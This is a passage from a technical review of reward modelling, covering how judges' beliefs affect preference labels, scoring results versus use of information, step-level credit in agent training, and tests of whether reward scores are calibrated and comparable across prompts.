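Here c is a single constant. A pattern of changes G′ belongs to ker B if it averages to zero under each of the judge's beliefs, like the changes of −6 and +6 in the example. It belongs to im Γ if rewards attached to individual states could add up to it. When only G′ = 0 meets both conditions, the labels determine the value of every history up to the constant c.

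This can happen if the judge's beliefs vary enough between observations. Suppose one log leaves the judge evenly split between histories a and b, and another leaves the judge 90 percent confident in a. The logs' expected values then differ by 0.4 times the difference in value between a and b. If β is 1 and the judge prefers the second log 69 percent of the time, the expected values differ by 0.8, so a is worth 2 more than b.

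The structure of the rewards can also remove the ambiguity. In another of the paper's examples, an empty log could mean that the agent installed a package without any messages or skipped the installation. Changing the values of whole histories in one particular pattern would leave every choice probability the same, but no set of rewards for individual states could produce that pattern. The labels therefore determine the values even though the judge can't tell what happened.

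All of this requires the developer to know what the judge believes. If the developer in the numerical example assumed 80 percent instead of 90, the estimated difference between a and b would be 2.7 instead of 2. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the estimated values. In their four tests with simulated judges, standard training led to the wrong behaviour every time, while training that accounted for the judge's beliefs led to the best behaviour in three. In one of those three, the labels were not enough to determine the answer according to the theory, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

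*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modelling which features the judge believes a piece of work has, because real judges don't have beliefs about every line of a hidden log. It also sketches how foundation models could help estimate those beliefs. Developers can reduce the problem directly by showing judges more of what happened, at least for some comparisons.

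### Should the judge score the result or the use of information?

Suppose a user asks whether a company's revenue rose last year, and it did. One language model has the annual report and answers that revenue rose. A second has only an older report, which suggests a 60 percent chance of a rise, but confidently gives the same answer. A third also has only the older report and answers that it can't tell. Suppose also that a correct answer is worth 10, a wrong one −10, and an honest admission of uncertainty 3.

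| Answer | Value of the result | Expected value given the information | Best expected value available | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It rose", from the annual report | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| "It rose", a guess from the older report | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| "I can't tell", from the older report | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A judge who scores the result will rate the guess as highly as the informed answer. If the judge instead scores how well each response uses the available information, the admission will rate as highly as the informed answer and the guess will rate lower, even though it was right. The shortfall in the last column is the version of regret that Knox and colleagues define for actions with uncertain outcomes. Under that definition, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

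Whether a judge should score the result or the use of information depends on what the developer will do with the score. If the developer is choosing an answer to show a user, the judge should score the result, because a correct answer is more useful than an admission of ignorance, even one that reflects the evidence well. For choosing training examples, the judge should score how well each response uses its information. A filter that kept only good results would keep lucky guesses, and a model trained on those would learn to guess.

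To score how well each writer used its information, the judge has to see what each one had and decide where the writer's responsibility began. If a developer gave the second model the older report, the table is fair. If the model could have searched for the annual report and didn't, scoring only its use of the older one would leave out the real mistake. When an agent gathers its own information, the judge should therefore assess its work from the beginning of the task and count poor searches as part of the shortfall.

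### Conversations and agent runs that diverge

Long conversations raise the same question of where a comparison should start. According to *MUSIC* (2025), data sets of preferences between conversations often contain pairs that differ only in the final turn. These are same-prompt comparisons, with the earlier turns as the prompt. *InterMT* (2025) considers both these pairs and comparisons of whole conversations that share only the opening question. Comparing whole conversations can take account of an early mistake that damaged everything after it, but a single label doesn't show which turn was responsible.

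*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) compares complete agent runs that have the same task and tools. The runs therefore start from equal conditions, and differences in what the agents find out along the way count as part of their performance.

Some training methods compare individual steps from different runs instead. In *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, He, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined methods that group steps by the agent's current state. Two agents might be looking at the same page of an online shop when only one has already checked the other products. If that agent then buys the right item, the method credits its last click for a success that may be due to the earlier search. The researchers found that comparing steps with the same state but different histories gave noticeably biased estimates of how good each action was, and that comparing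 whole runs gave even more biased estimates.

Requiring identical histories avoids this bias but leaves few comparisons. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such comparisons provided no training signal for 33.7 percent of steps in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 44.5 percent in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. A step gets no signal if it has no match or if all matching steps led to the same outcome. The paper keeps exact matching for comparing actions and adds a separate estimate of each step's progress.

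He and colleagues instead combine strict and loose comparisons. They estimate each action's advantage several times, first among all steps with the same current state, then among those that also share the previous state, and so on. The estimate that requires k matching earlier states gets a weight proportional to (k + 1)^α. If α is 1 and the method looks back at most two states, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The method outperformed earlier ones on WebShop and ALFWorld. *A^2Agent* (2026) uses a similar combination for agents that search through code, and compares whole runs when too few steps share a history.

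Matching can also remove differences that the agent should be responsible for. *Stratified GRPO* (2025) groups runs of search agents by how many searches they made, and reports average scores up to 11.3 points higher than GRPO's on seven question-answering benchmarks. But the agent usually decides how often to search. If training compared only runs with the same number of searches, it would never compare a run that stopped too early with one that kept searching, so the agent would have no incentive to search again.

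## How can one test whether scores are comparable and calibrated across prompts?

Most benchmarks test a reward model by its within-prompt accuracy, the share of same-prompt pairs that it ranks as people do. This test can't detect a wrong prompt offset, because the offset cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Adding a different random number to each prompt's scores would leave the accuracy unchanged, however many pairs the benchmark contained.

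### Winners against other prompts' losers

Xu and colleagues therefore also measure global accuracy. They draw two comparisons at random, take the preferred response from one and the rejected response from the other, and count how often the preferred response scores higher. In their example of a model that scores one pair 101 and 100 (prompt A) and another 1 and 0 (prompt B), there are four equally likely draws:

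| Preferred response from | Rejected response from | Scores | Right order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 101 and 100 | Yes |
| A | B | 101 and 0 | Yes |
| B | A | 1 and 100 | No |
| B | B | 1 and 0 | Yes |

Within-prompt accuracy is perfect, but global accuracy is 3/4. The model is right only half the time in the two draws that mix the prompts, and nearly all draws in a large test set mix prompts. If we centre each pair's scores on zero, both prompts have scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and global accuracy rises to 1. Xu and colleagues also prove that the average loss on these mixed pairs exceeds the ordinary same-prompt loss by at most a quarter of the variance of the pairs' mean scores.

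Global accuracy needs only ordinary preference labels, but it counts every winner as better than every loser, even when they answer different prompts. Suppose the responses to prompt A have true qualities of 5 and 4, and those to prompt B have 2 and 1. A reward model that reproduced these values would have a global accuracy of 3/4, because B's winner is worse than A's loser. Centring the scores within each prompt would raise global accuracy to 1, but it would erase the real difference in quality between the two pairs. Bansal and colleagues found that people do sometimes prefer the losing response to one prompt over the winning response to another. Global accuracy is a suitable test for *PerSPL*, which has to predict whether a response would have won its comparison, but a poor one for a filter that should keep the best answers in a pool.

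### The area under the ROC curve

A better test for such a filter uses labels on single responses, such as "good" or "bad", with the same standard for every prompt. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of good responses that score above a cut-off against the share of bad responses that do, for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve is the probability that a random good response outscores a random bad one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Global accuracy is the same quantity with "preferred" and "rejected" in place of "good" and "bad".

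*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses this area to compare its reward model with others trained on pairs. The comparison uses 948 responses from real conversations. A language model labeled each one by judging from the user's next message whether the user was satisfied, so nobody had to compare answers to different prompts. But some users are harder to please, and if people with programming questions complain more readily than people who want a poem, the labels don't reflect a single standard.

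The area under the ROC curve depends almost entirely on comparisons between prompts. In a pool of 378 prompts with four responses each, only 0.2 percent of all pairs share a prompt. A model can therefore do well even if its scores depend only on the prompt. Suppose that half the prompts ask for sums and half for proofs, and that 90 percent of the sums are good but only 20 percent of the proofs are. A model that gave every sum a 1 and every proof a 0 would have an area of 0.85, although it would give all answers to the same prompt the same score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski score the same generic reply after every prompt. Those scores could serve as a control, because the area calculated from them would show how much the prompt alone explains.

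The area also depends only on the order of the scores, so a developer can't use it to choose a cut-off or to check whether the probabilities calculated from the scores are right.

### Calibration within prompts and between them

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, define calibration formally for rankings of any length, including pairs. To measure it, they sort predictions into bins by size and compare the average prediction in each bin with what people actually chose. If bin b contains n_b of the n predictions, then

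expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed share in bin b − average prediction in bin b|

They applied this measure to reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where a model picks the best of four responses to a prompt. Better calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was imperfect and was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. All four responses answer the same prompt, so an offset cancels here too. Peng and colleagues also tested calibration on same-prompt pairs, and added the ROC test because those pairs could not be used to check whether scores were comparable across prompts.

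A reward model can be perfectly calibrated within prompts but badly calibrated between them. Suppose prompts A and B each have one response with a true score of 1 and one with a true score of 0, and the model adds 2 to both of A's scores but leaves B's unchanged. The difference between the two responses to each prompt is still correct, but A's worse response now scores 2 while B's better response scores 1.

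| Pair | True scores | Model's scores | People who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 1 and 0 | 3 and 2 | 73% | 73% |
| B1 and B2 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 73% | 73% |
| A1 and B1 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 50% | 88% |
| A2 and B2 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 50% | 88% |
| A1 and B2 | 1 and 0 | 3 and 0 | 73% | 95% |
| A2 and B1 | 0 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 27% | 73% |

A1 and B1 are equally good, but the model predicts that 88 percent of people will prefer A1. Its predictions are exactly right for the same-prompt pairs but wrong by an average of 36 percentage points for the four cross-prompt pairs.

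### Drawing a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows such errors. The developer draws random pairs of responses to different prompts from the pool where the scores will be used, and calculates σ(score gap) for each pair, which is the predicted probability that people prefer the first response. The developer then tells people what "better" means and asks them to choose the better response in each pair. The developer groups the pairs into about ten bins by predicted probability and plots how often people preferred the first response against the average prediction in each bin. If the model is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal but not exactly on it, because with 100 pairs in each bin, chance alone produces an expected calibration error of about three percentage points.

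If the order within each pair is random, prompt offsets make the curve flatter than the diagonal. For example, suppose true scores and offsets are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Where the model predicts 88 percent, people prefer the first response only about 70 percent of the time. But the curve also flattens if annotators are less consistent when comparing across prompts.

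To separate these explanations, the developer can put the same kind of prompt, such as arithmetic, first in every pair. If the model scores arithmetic answers 2 points too high, people will prefer them in only 12 percent of the pairs for which the model predicts 50 percent. Inconsistent annotators would still split evenly on those pairs, but a shared bias against easy questions would also shift the result. The logistic regression from the simplified pairs method can then estimate the offset from this shift.

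A diagram for the whole pool can also hide errors that cancel. A model might predict 73 percent for two kinds of pair when the true figures are 88 and 58 percent, which average 73. Thies and colleagues describe a forecaster who predicts a 30 percent chance of rain in two situations, when it rains 20 percent of the time in one and 40 percent in the other. Separate diagrams for different kinds of prompt would reveal these errors.

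Same-prompt labels can't replace the human choices in this diagram, because nobody has compared the two responses in each pair. Ratings of single responses can only partly replace those choices. If one response is rated 4 and the other 3, we know which the raters thought better, but not how often people would choose it. With ratings, it is simpler to plot the average rating against the reward score, with a separate line for each kind of prompt. The lines should coincide if the scores are comparable and the raters applied one standard.

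Developers often correct poor calibration by applying one increasing function to all the scores. This can't remove prompt offsets, because it leaves all the scores in the same order. In the example with scores of 101, 100, 1 and 0, global accuracy would still be 3/4.

### High overall agreement, poor choices

A test that pools all prompts can fail in the opposite way. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, splits each score into two parts:

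score = average score for the prompt + the response's difference from that average

The reference ratings also consist of an average for each prompt and each response's difference from that average. The overall correlation between scores and ratings combines agreement about the averages with agreement about the differences, but best-of-n selection depends only on the differences. Suppose four responses to a prompt have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and a judge gives them all the same score. Choosing among them at random gives an average quality of 0.74. The judge could still have a high overall correlation if it gave high scores on prompts with good responses and low scores on prompts with bad ones.

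Landesberg tested the August 2025 version of GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100, one at a time, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference ratings supplied with the data.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall correlation | 0.47 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| Judge picked the best of four responses | 31.6% |
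| Share of the possible gain recovered | 21.0% |

The possible gain is the difference in average quality between always picking the best response and picking at random. Differences between prompt averages accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the ratings. We estimate from these figures that agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 to the overall correlation of 0.47, so the correlation would still have been about 0.41 if the judge's scores within each prompt had been pure noise.

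The choice of test responses also affects the results. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad fifth response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the recovered gain to 67.2 percent, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four.

Overall correlation still had some use for choosing a judge. Landesberg tested five judges on a sample of 500 prompts. Each judge's overall correlation was higher than its correlation within prompts, but ranking the judges by overall correlation gave the same order as ranking them by recovered gain, from GPT-5.2 (0.87 and 69.4 percent) down to Llama 3.3 70B (0.31 and 18.6 percent).

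### Ties and direct comparisons

Part of the problem in the main test was that GPT-5 used only about 20 scores. It gave both responses the same score in 66.5 percent of same-prompt pairs, while the reference ratings tied in 16.1 percent. Landesberg rounded the scores to a 20-step scale, found almost no change, and concluded that coarse scoring wasn't the whole explanation. This is weak evidence, because the judge was already using about 20 values.

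Landesberg addressed this by showing the judge two responses and asking which was better. On 7,000 pairs, the change reduced ties from 59.8 to 3.9 percent and raised the recovered gain from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response, which made the task easier for both methods.

The improvement didn't carry over to a stricter test with four responses. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2 percent of the possible gain when it scored each response separately, but only 12.3 percent when it compared all six pairs. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8 percent with separate scores and 68.6 percent with comparisons. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8 percent is far from its 21.0 percent in the main test, so the two settings can't be very alike.

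Landesberg also passed the five judges' scores through rising curves fitted to the ratings. This raised the overall correlation by about 23 percent on average but hardly changed the recovered gain, because a rising curve doesn't change which response to a prompt scores highest.

Landesberg's remedy still compares only responses to the same prompt, so it would not help a filter that compares responses to different prompts. Such a filter benefits when the judge and the ratings agree about each prompt's average score, as long as the ratings apply one standard to every prompt. Developers can report one correlation for these averages and another for the differences between responses to the same prompt, to see which a judge predicts well.

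### Do equally good answers get equal scores?

Test researchers check for differential item functioning to find questions that are unfair to some candidates. They compare candidates of equal ability from different groups, who should have the same chance of answering a question correctly.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied this idea to nine language models that rated hate speech. They used human ratings to fix how hateful each of 5,990 social media comments was, then tested whether the models' ratings still depended on which group a comment targeted. Of the 126 combinations of model and group, 82 showed a statistically significant effect. For example, all nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human ratings implied. With ten questions about each comment, even small effects can be significant, so the size of the effects matters more than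 how many are significant.

To adapt the check to a reward model, a developer can test whether equally good answers to different kinds of prompt get the same score:

1. Choose the kinds of prompt to compare, such as sums and proofs, or easy and hard prompts. Measure difficulty separately, for example by how often other language models fail.
2. Have several people rate each response against one written standard, without seeing the reward scores. Subtract the overall average from the ratings, so that 0 means an average response.
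3. Fit the equation score = a + b × rating + d × kind + e × rating × kind, where kind is 1 for proofs and 0 for sums.
4. Look at d, the difference in score between a proof and a sum that both have an average rating. If d is −1.2, the model scores the proof 1.2 points lower.
5. Look at e, which shows whether one rating point is worth a different number of reward points for proofs.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, because all the responses to a prompt share its offset.

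Noisy ratings can make a perfect reward model look miscalibrated. Suppose that answers to sums are better than proofs by one rating point on average, and that 60 percent of the variance in ratings within each kind reflects real quality. If a sum and a proof both get a 3, the sum is probably better by 0.4 points, because a 3 is low for a sum and high for a proof, and unusual ratings are more often mistakes. A perfect reward model would then give the sum a higher score, and d would not be zero. Averaging ratings from more people reduces this problem.

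Modrzejewski and Radzikowski made a simpler comparison that mostly avoids this problem, because the average human ratings were about equal. They divided 356 prompts into a shorter and a longer half. People rated the answers to the longer half 0.05 lower for helpfulness, with a 95 percent interval for the difference from −0.19 to 0.08. Yet all 17 released models in the comparison gave the answers to longer prompts lower scores, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. For ten of them, the gap was larger than the human one by more than chance would explain.

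They also tried a check that doesn't require sorting prompts into kinds. They predicted a response's score from its own rating and the rating of another response to the same prompt. On HelpSteer, a data set with one rater per response, the other response's rating helped predict the score for every model. This could mean that the scores contain a prompt offset. But a single rating is noisy, so the second rating may help only because it gives more information about how good the answers to that prompt really are.

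None of these checks can find an error that the raters share with the reward model, such as a bias towards easy prompts.

### Choosing a test

| Use of the scores | Suitable test | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among responses to one prompt | Within-prompt accuracy, tie rate and share of the possible gain recovered | Same-prompt preferences for accuracy, ratings for the gain |
| Guessing whether a response would win its own comparison | Global accuracy | Same-prompt preferences |
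| Keeping the best part of a pool | Average rating of the responses kept, or area under the ROC curve | Ratings of single responses, or good and bad labels |
| Accepting every response above a fixed score | Share of acceptable responses just above the cut-off, for each kind of prompt | Acceptable and unacceptable labels |
| Predicting choices between answers to different prompts | Reliability diagram | Human cross-prompt comparisons |
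| Finding kinds of prompt that score too high or too low | Differential functioning check | Several ratings of each response |

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski mainly evaluate a filter by the average rating of the responses it keeps. This is more direct than the area under the ROC curve, where misranking two responses that the filter would discard anyway counts as much as a mistake at the cut-off. A developer who plans to reuse a fixed cut-off should also test it on new prompts, as they did, because the share of responses above it may change.

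## Do reward models trained on same-prompt pairs reach a common scale anyway?

Reward models trained on same-prompt pairs partly reach a common scale. Adding a different random offset to each prompt's scores wouldn't change the training loss, but the offsets in real reward models are less random than that. Filtering responses by raw score usually keeps better ones than filtering after subtracting each prompt's average. However, the same models also score responses to some prompts too high or too low for reasons unrelated to quality.

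### Predicting a prompt's average reward

If offsets were random, nobody could predict a prompt's average reward from its text. Hasanaliyev and colleagues, who built the router that predicts rewards before any model has responded, measured how accurate such predictions are. They drew 1,000 prompts from each of four categories and used three released reward models, all trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Their predictor was a linear model that takes a 1,024-number embedding of each prompt as input. They fitted it to half of the prompts and tested it on the other half.

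They report R², the share of the variance in average rewards that the predictions explain. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the overall average, and a negative value is worse. The ranges below cover the five language models that wrote the responses.

| Reward model | All prompts | Coding | Mathematics | Following instructions | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant-RM | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
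| GRM-2B | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| InternLM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

A prompt's text would not predict random offsets, so they can make up at most about half of the variance in average rewards for OpenAssistant-RM. For InternLM, they could make up more than three-quarters. Part of the overall figure comes from differences between categories, such as coding and chat. Within mathematics, the predictions for GRM-2B and InternLM were hardly better than guessing.

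An offset can be predictable from the prompt and still be wrong. If a developer subtracted 2 points from the reward for every answer to an arithmetic prompt, a linear model could easily learn the pattern, and R² might rise. A prompt's average reward also combines the offset with the real quality of the responses, and the prompt's text may predict either. Hasanaliyev and colleagues found that their router also worked on multiple-choice questions where the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Those rewards have no arbitrary offset, so the prompts must have contained some information about how well each model would do.

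The router's success is weak evidence about offsets, though. It gave a better trade-off between reward and computing cost than always using one language model or choosing at random, but an offset shared by all five language models cancels when the router compares them. Such an offset also cancels in the fitting if all five predictors learn from the same prompts. The predictors use ridge regression, whose predictions are linear in the values it is fitted to, so a shared offset changes all five predictions equally.

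Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest two reasons why average rewards are predictable, and call both speculation. First, reward models start as pretrained language models and are then trained on many prompts with only a few responses each, so a single scale for all prompts may be the easiest way for them to generalise. Second, some responses, such as refusals, may get low scores whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts a common reference point.

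Refusals could help put scores for different prompts on a common scale. Suppose a refusal scores −3 after every prompt. If people prefer a helpful answer to a refusal by 4 points on one prompt and by 2 on another, the helpful answers will score 1 and −1, and the difference between them will reflect how much better each is than a refusal. This works only if refusing is equally bad for every prompt. Refusing to give a chili recipe is unhelpful, but refusing to explain how to steal a neighbour's wifi may be the best answer. Nobody has tested either explanation by changing the training data and measuring the offsets.

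### One network in place of many models

The way reward models work gives some support to the idea that a shared network favours a single scale. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that the Bradley-Terry model is meant for items that people can compare directly. In principle, each prompt therefore has its own Bradley-Terry model with its own parameters. A reward model replaces all of these with one network and one set of weights.

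The network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, the hidden state h(x, y), and the final layer multiplies it by a single list of weights W:

r(x, y) = W · h(x, y)

As in the earlier linear model with a weight for length, training adjusts W only through differences between responses to the same prompt, but the finished model also applies W to whatever those responses share. If one direction in the hidden state represents factual errors, training on pairs where one answer has more errors will make W penalise that direction. If all the answers to a prompt contain errors, their average score will then correctly be low. But if the same direction also represents a topic, every answer on that topic will lose points.

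Hong and colleagues tested how well the shared weights generalise. They trained reward models on labels from another reward model, ArmoRM, and compared their rankings with ArmoRM's on new prompts. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For one standard Bradley-Terry model, τ was 0.705 when the responses came from the same language models as in training, and 0.587 when they came from other language models.

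If the reward model had learned a separate rule for each training prompt, it would have had nothing to apply to new prompts. Much of what it learned therefore holds across prompts, which is necessary for a common scale. The drop with new response writers suggests that it also learned features of particular writing styles. Both figures measure rankings within a prompt, so they don't show whether the average scores for different prompts are right.

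The paper's remedy for unstable rewards, a penalty on the square of each training batch's average reward, affects offsets only slightly. If two prompts in the same batch have offsets of 5 and −5, the offsets cancel and add nothing to the penalty. With random batches of 100 prompts, the offsets contribute only a hundredth of their variance to the expected penalty. The penalty also applies equally to arbitrary offsets and to those that reflect a real difference in quality between prompts.

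### How much depends on the response alone?

A common scale could also come from the response itself. If a reward model ignored the prompt, it would always give the same text the same score, so no prompt could have an arbitrary offset. But the scale would be nearly useless, because "42" would get the same score for 17 + 25, where it is right, as for 17 + 26, where it is wrong.

Some reward models seem to tend toward a common scale. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs that QRM-Llama3-8B had seen in training and replaced each prompt with random prompts from the same data set. The gap between the two responses' scores stayed centred near its original value. Even without the original prompt, the model often gave the higher score to the response people had preferred.

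Mao and colleagues split the score gap between two responses into a part that depends only on the responses and a part that also depends on the prompt. They choose the response-only part so that, after it is subtracted, each response's probability of being preferred averages one half across prompts. For example, if the gap is 3 with one prompt and 1 with another equally likely prompt, the response-only part is 2. The remaining gaps are 1 and −1, which give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, an average of one half.

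They then trained reward models mainly on pairs with small response-only gaps. In one test, people preferred the longer response in 80 percent of the training pairs, and ordinary training soon produced a model that scored longer responses higher. Choosing pairs by the new method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of same-prompt comparisons, from 50.6 to 55.8 percent. Scoring longer responses higher also affects comparisons between prompts, since some questions need longer answers than others.

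But score gaps can't show how much the scores themselves depend on the prompt. Suppose two responses score 6 and 4 with their own prompt, and 1 and −1 with an unrelated one. The gap is 2 both times, although each score has fallen by 5.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured score levels directly and found that they depend heavily on the prompt. For the six released models in their core analysis, replacing the prompt with a random one lowered a response's score by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. In a statistical breakdown of the scores, whether a response was paired with its own prompt mattered 4 to 18 times as much as which response it was. QRM-Llama3-8B was not among these models, but the two findings are compatible, because a reward model can give any response a lower score under the wrong prompt and still prefer the same one of two responses.

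This penalty may help to create a common scale, as Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest refusals might. An irrelevant answer is bad for almost any prompt, so giving all irrelevant answers low scores would align the low ends of different prompts' scales. It would do less to align the scores of good answers, which a filter has to compare.

### Selecting from a pool

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's Poolwise protocol directly tests whether a reward model's scores are comparable across prompts. It pools responses to many prompts, keeps a fixed number with the highest scores, and measures selected quality, the average rating those responses received from another source. It reports within-prompt accuracy separately, so a developer can see whether a model ranks responses to one prompt well but selects poorly from the whole pool.

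The main pool came from HelpSteer, in which people rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping a random 30 percent of the responses would give an average rating of 2.83, and keeping the 30 percent that people rated highest would give 3.73. Selecting by raw score gave averages of 3.20 to 3.33 across the six models, or about 41 to 56 percent of the possible improvement over random selection.

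Some of that improvement comes from choosing the better responses to each prompt, which same-prompt training teaches. To separate this from the effect of the prompts' average scores, the researchers used reference centring. Two small language models each wrote six more responses to every prompt, and the researchers subtracted the average score of these 12 from the score of each response to that prompt in the pool. This preserves the ranking within every prompt, so it can only change how many responses the filter keeps for each prompt.

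| Reward model | Training labels | Responses replaced | Average rating of those removed | Average rating of those added | Change in selected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.15 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.15 |
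| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.13 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.07 |

Centring made the selection worse for all six models, and every 95 percent interval lies below zero. The last column is the share of responses replaced multiplied by the difference between the two average ratings. For the first model, that is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31), or −0.33. The losses occurred at every cut-off the researchers tried, from keeping 10 to 70 percent of the pool.

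Only the first three models test whether training on same-prompt pairs produces a common scale, because the other three trained on ratings of single responses, which contain direct information about prompt averages. The three trained on pairs still lost at least as much from centring. Their raw scores selected responses with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.27, close to the 3.28 to 3.33 of the models trained on ratings, two of which, ArmoRM and DPA, had also trained on HelpSteer data. Tulu-3 is the clearest case because it learned from pairs and lost 0.15 points from centring, with no documented training on HelpSteer or its successor, HelpSteer2.

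### Why the loss matters

The raw and centred scores differ only by an offset for each prompt, so they fit same-prompt labels equally well. Training could have produced either, or any number of others, but the raw scores it did produce select better responses than the centred ones.

The prompts' raw averages therefore contain information about response quality. After centring, the filter kept 29 to 102 fewer responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses, and 28 to 91 more from the third with the worst. In a related test, a predictor fitted on half the prompts used only prompt-level information, so it couldn't distinguish between responses to the same prompt. On the other half, the responses it selected had average ratings of 3.02 to 3.15, compared with 2.83 for random selection.

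Centring removes both arbitrary offsets and real differences in quality. It made the selection worse here, which shows that, for these ratings, the useful information in the offsets outweighed the errors. Individual offsets could still be wrong.

Poor reference responses could also explain the loss, since they were more than twice as long as the HelpSteer responses and came from small models. But the loss remained when the researchers used only one of the two reference models. With six responses from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, the loss shrank to between 0.02 and 0.26 points, and for DPA it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Random variation among the 12 references accounted for only 2 to 4 percent of the variance in their averages. The researchers also tried subtracting only a fraction of the reference average, which they chose using half of the prompts. The best fraction was zero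 in 11 of 12 cases and a tenth in the other.

The HelpSteer ratings don't account for prompt difficulty, so a developer looking for unusually good attempts at hard prompts might still prefer some of the responses that centring added.

### Summaries, instructions and closed models

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated the test on two other kinds of task. One pool, from a data set called RoSE, contained eight summaries of each of 500 news articles. They measured quality by the share of key facts from a reference summary that each summary included. Centring lowered this share for five of the six models, by up to 0.052, and raised it by 0.003 for the sixth, ArmoRM. ArmoRM's gain and Tulu-3's loss of 0.007 were both within the margin of error.

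The other pool had six responses to each of 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check, such as a limit on the number of words. Centring lowered the share of selected responses that followed all their instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points, and the loss was clear for every model. Prompt averages matter in this pool because all six responses passed on 218 prompts, giving 1,308 correct responses. The filter keeps only 974 responses, so a filter that identified those prompts could select only correct responses without ranking any within a prompt.

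Two closed language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also did worse after centring. The researchers asked each model to rate every HelpSteer response ten times and averaged the ratings. The responses selected using raw ratings averaged 3.23 for Sonnet and 3.26 for Haiku, and centring lowered these averages by 0.10 and 0.22 points. Both models rate single responses, so their results aren't evidence about training on pairs, but they show that prompt averages can be useful in more than one kind of scorer.

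### Scores that vary too much between prompts

If the offsets were right, scores would differ between prompts about as much as quality does. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated what share of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than among responses to the same prompt. For example, if two responses to one prompt score 5 and 4 and two responses to another score 1 and 0, most of the variation is between prompts. A share near zero means that scores for the same prompt are no more alike than scores for different prompts.

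| Data set | Human ratings | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | −0.01 | 0.34 to 0.64 (six models) |
| HelpSteer | 0.26 | 0.45 to 0.65 (18 models) |

The small negative figure is an estimate of a share close to zero. On HelpSteer2, people saw almost no consistent difference in helpfulness between prompts, while the reward models' scores differed greatly. The evidence from HelpSteer is weaker because each response had only one rater, and noise in the ratings makes people's share look smaller than it is. The corrected share is between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable the ratings were, and this overlaps with the models' range. On HelpSteer2, the same raters judged both responses in sequence, which may have led them to exaggerate the contrast within each pair, lowering the share.

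A large share also doesn't prove that a filter will choose badly. Applying the same increasing function to all the scores can change the share without changing which responses the filter keeps. In the HelpSteer selections, though, the offsets leave much to correct. If someone who knew the ratings chose how many responses to keep from each prompt, without changing how the responses were ranked within it, the quality of the selected responses would rise by another 0.36 to 0.48 points. Part of that gain would come from fitting noise in single ratings, so no real scorer could achieve all of it. But the researchers did improve selection in their own training experiment by teaching models each prompt's average rating.

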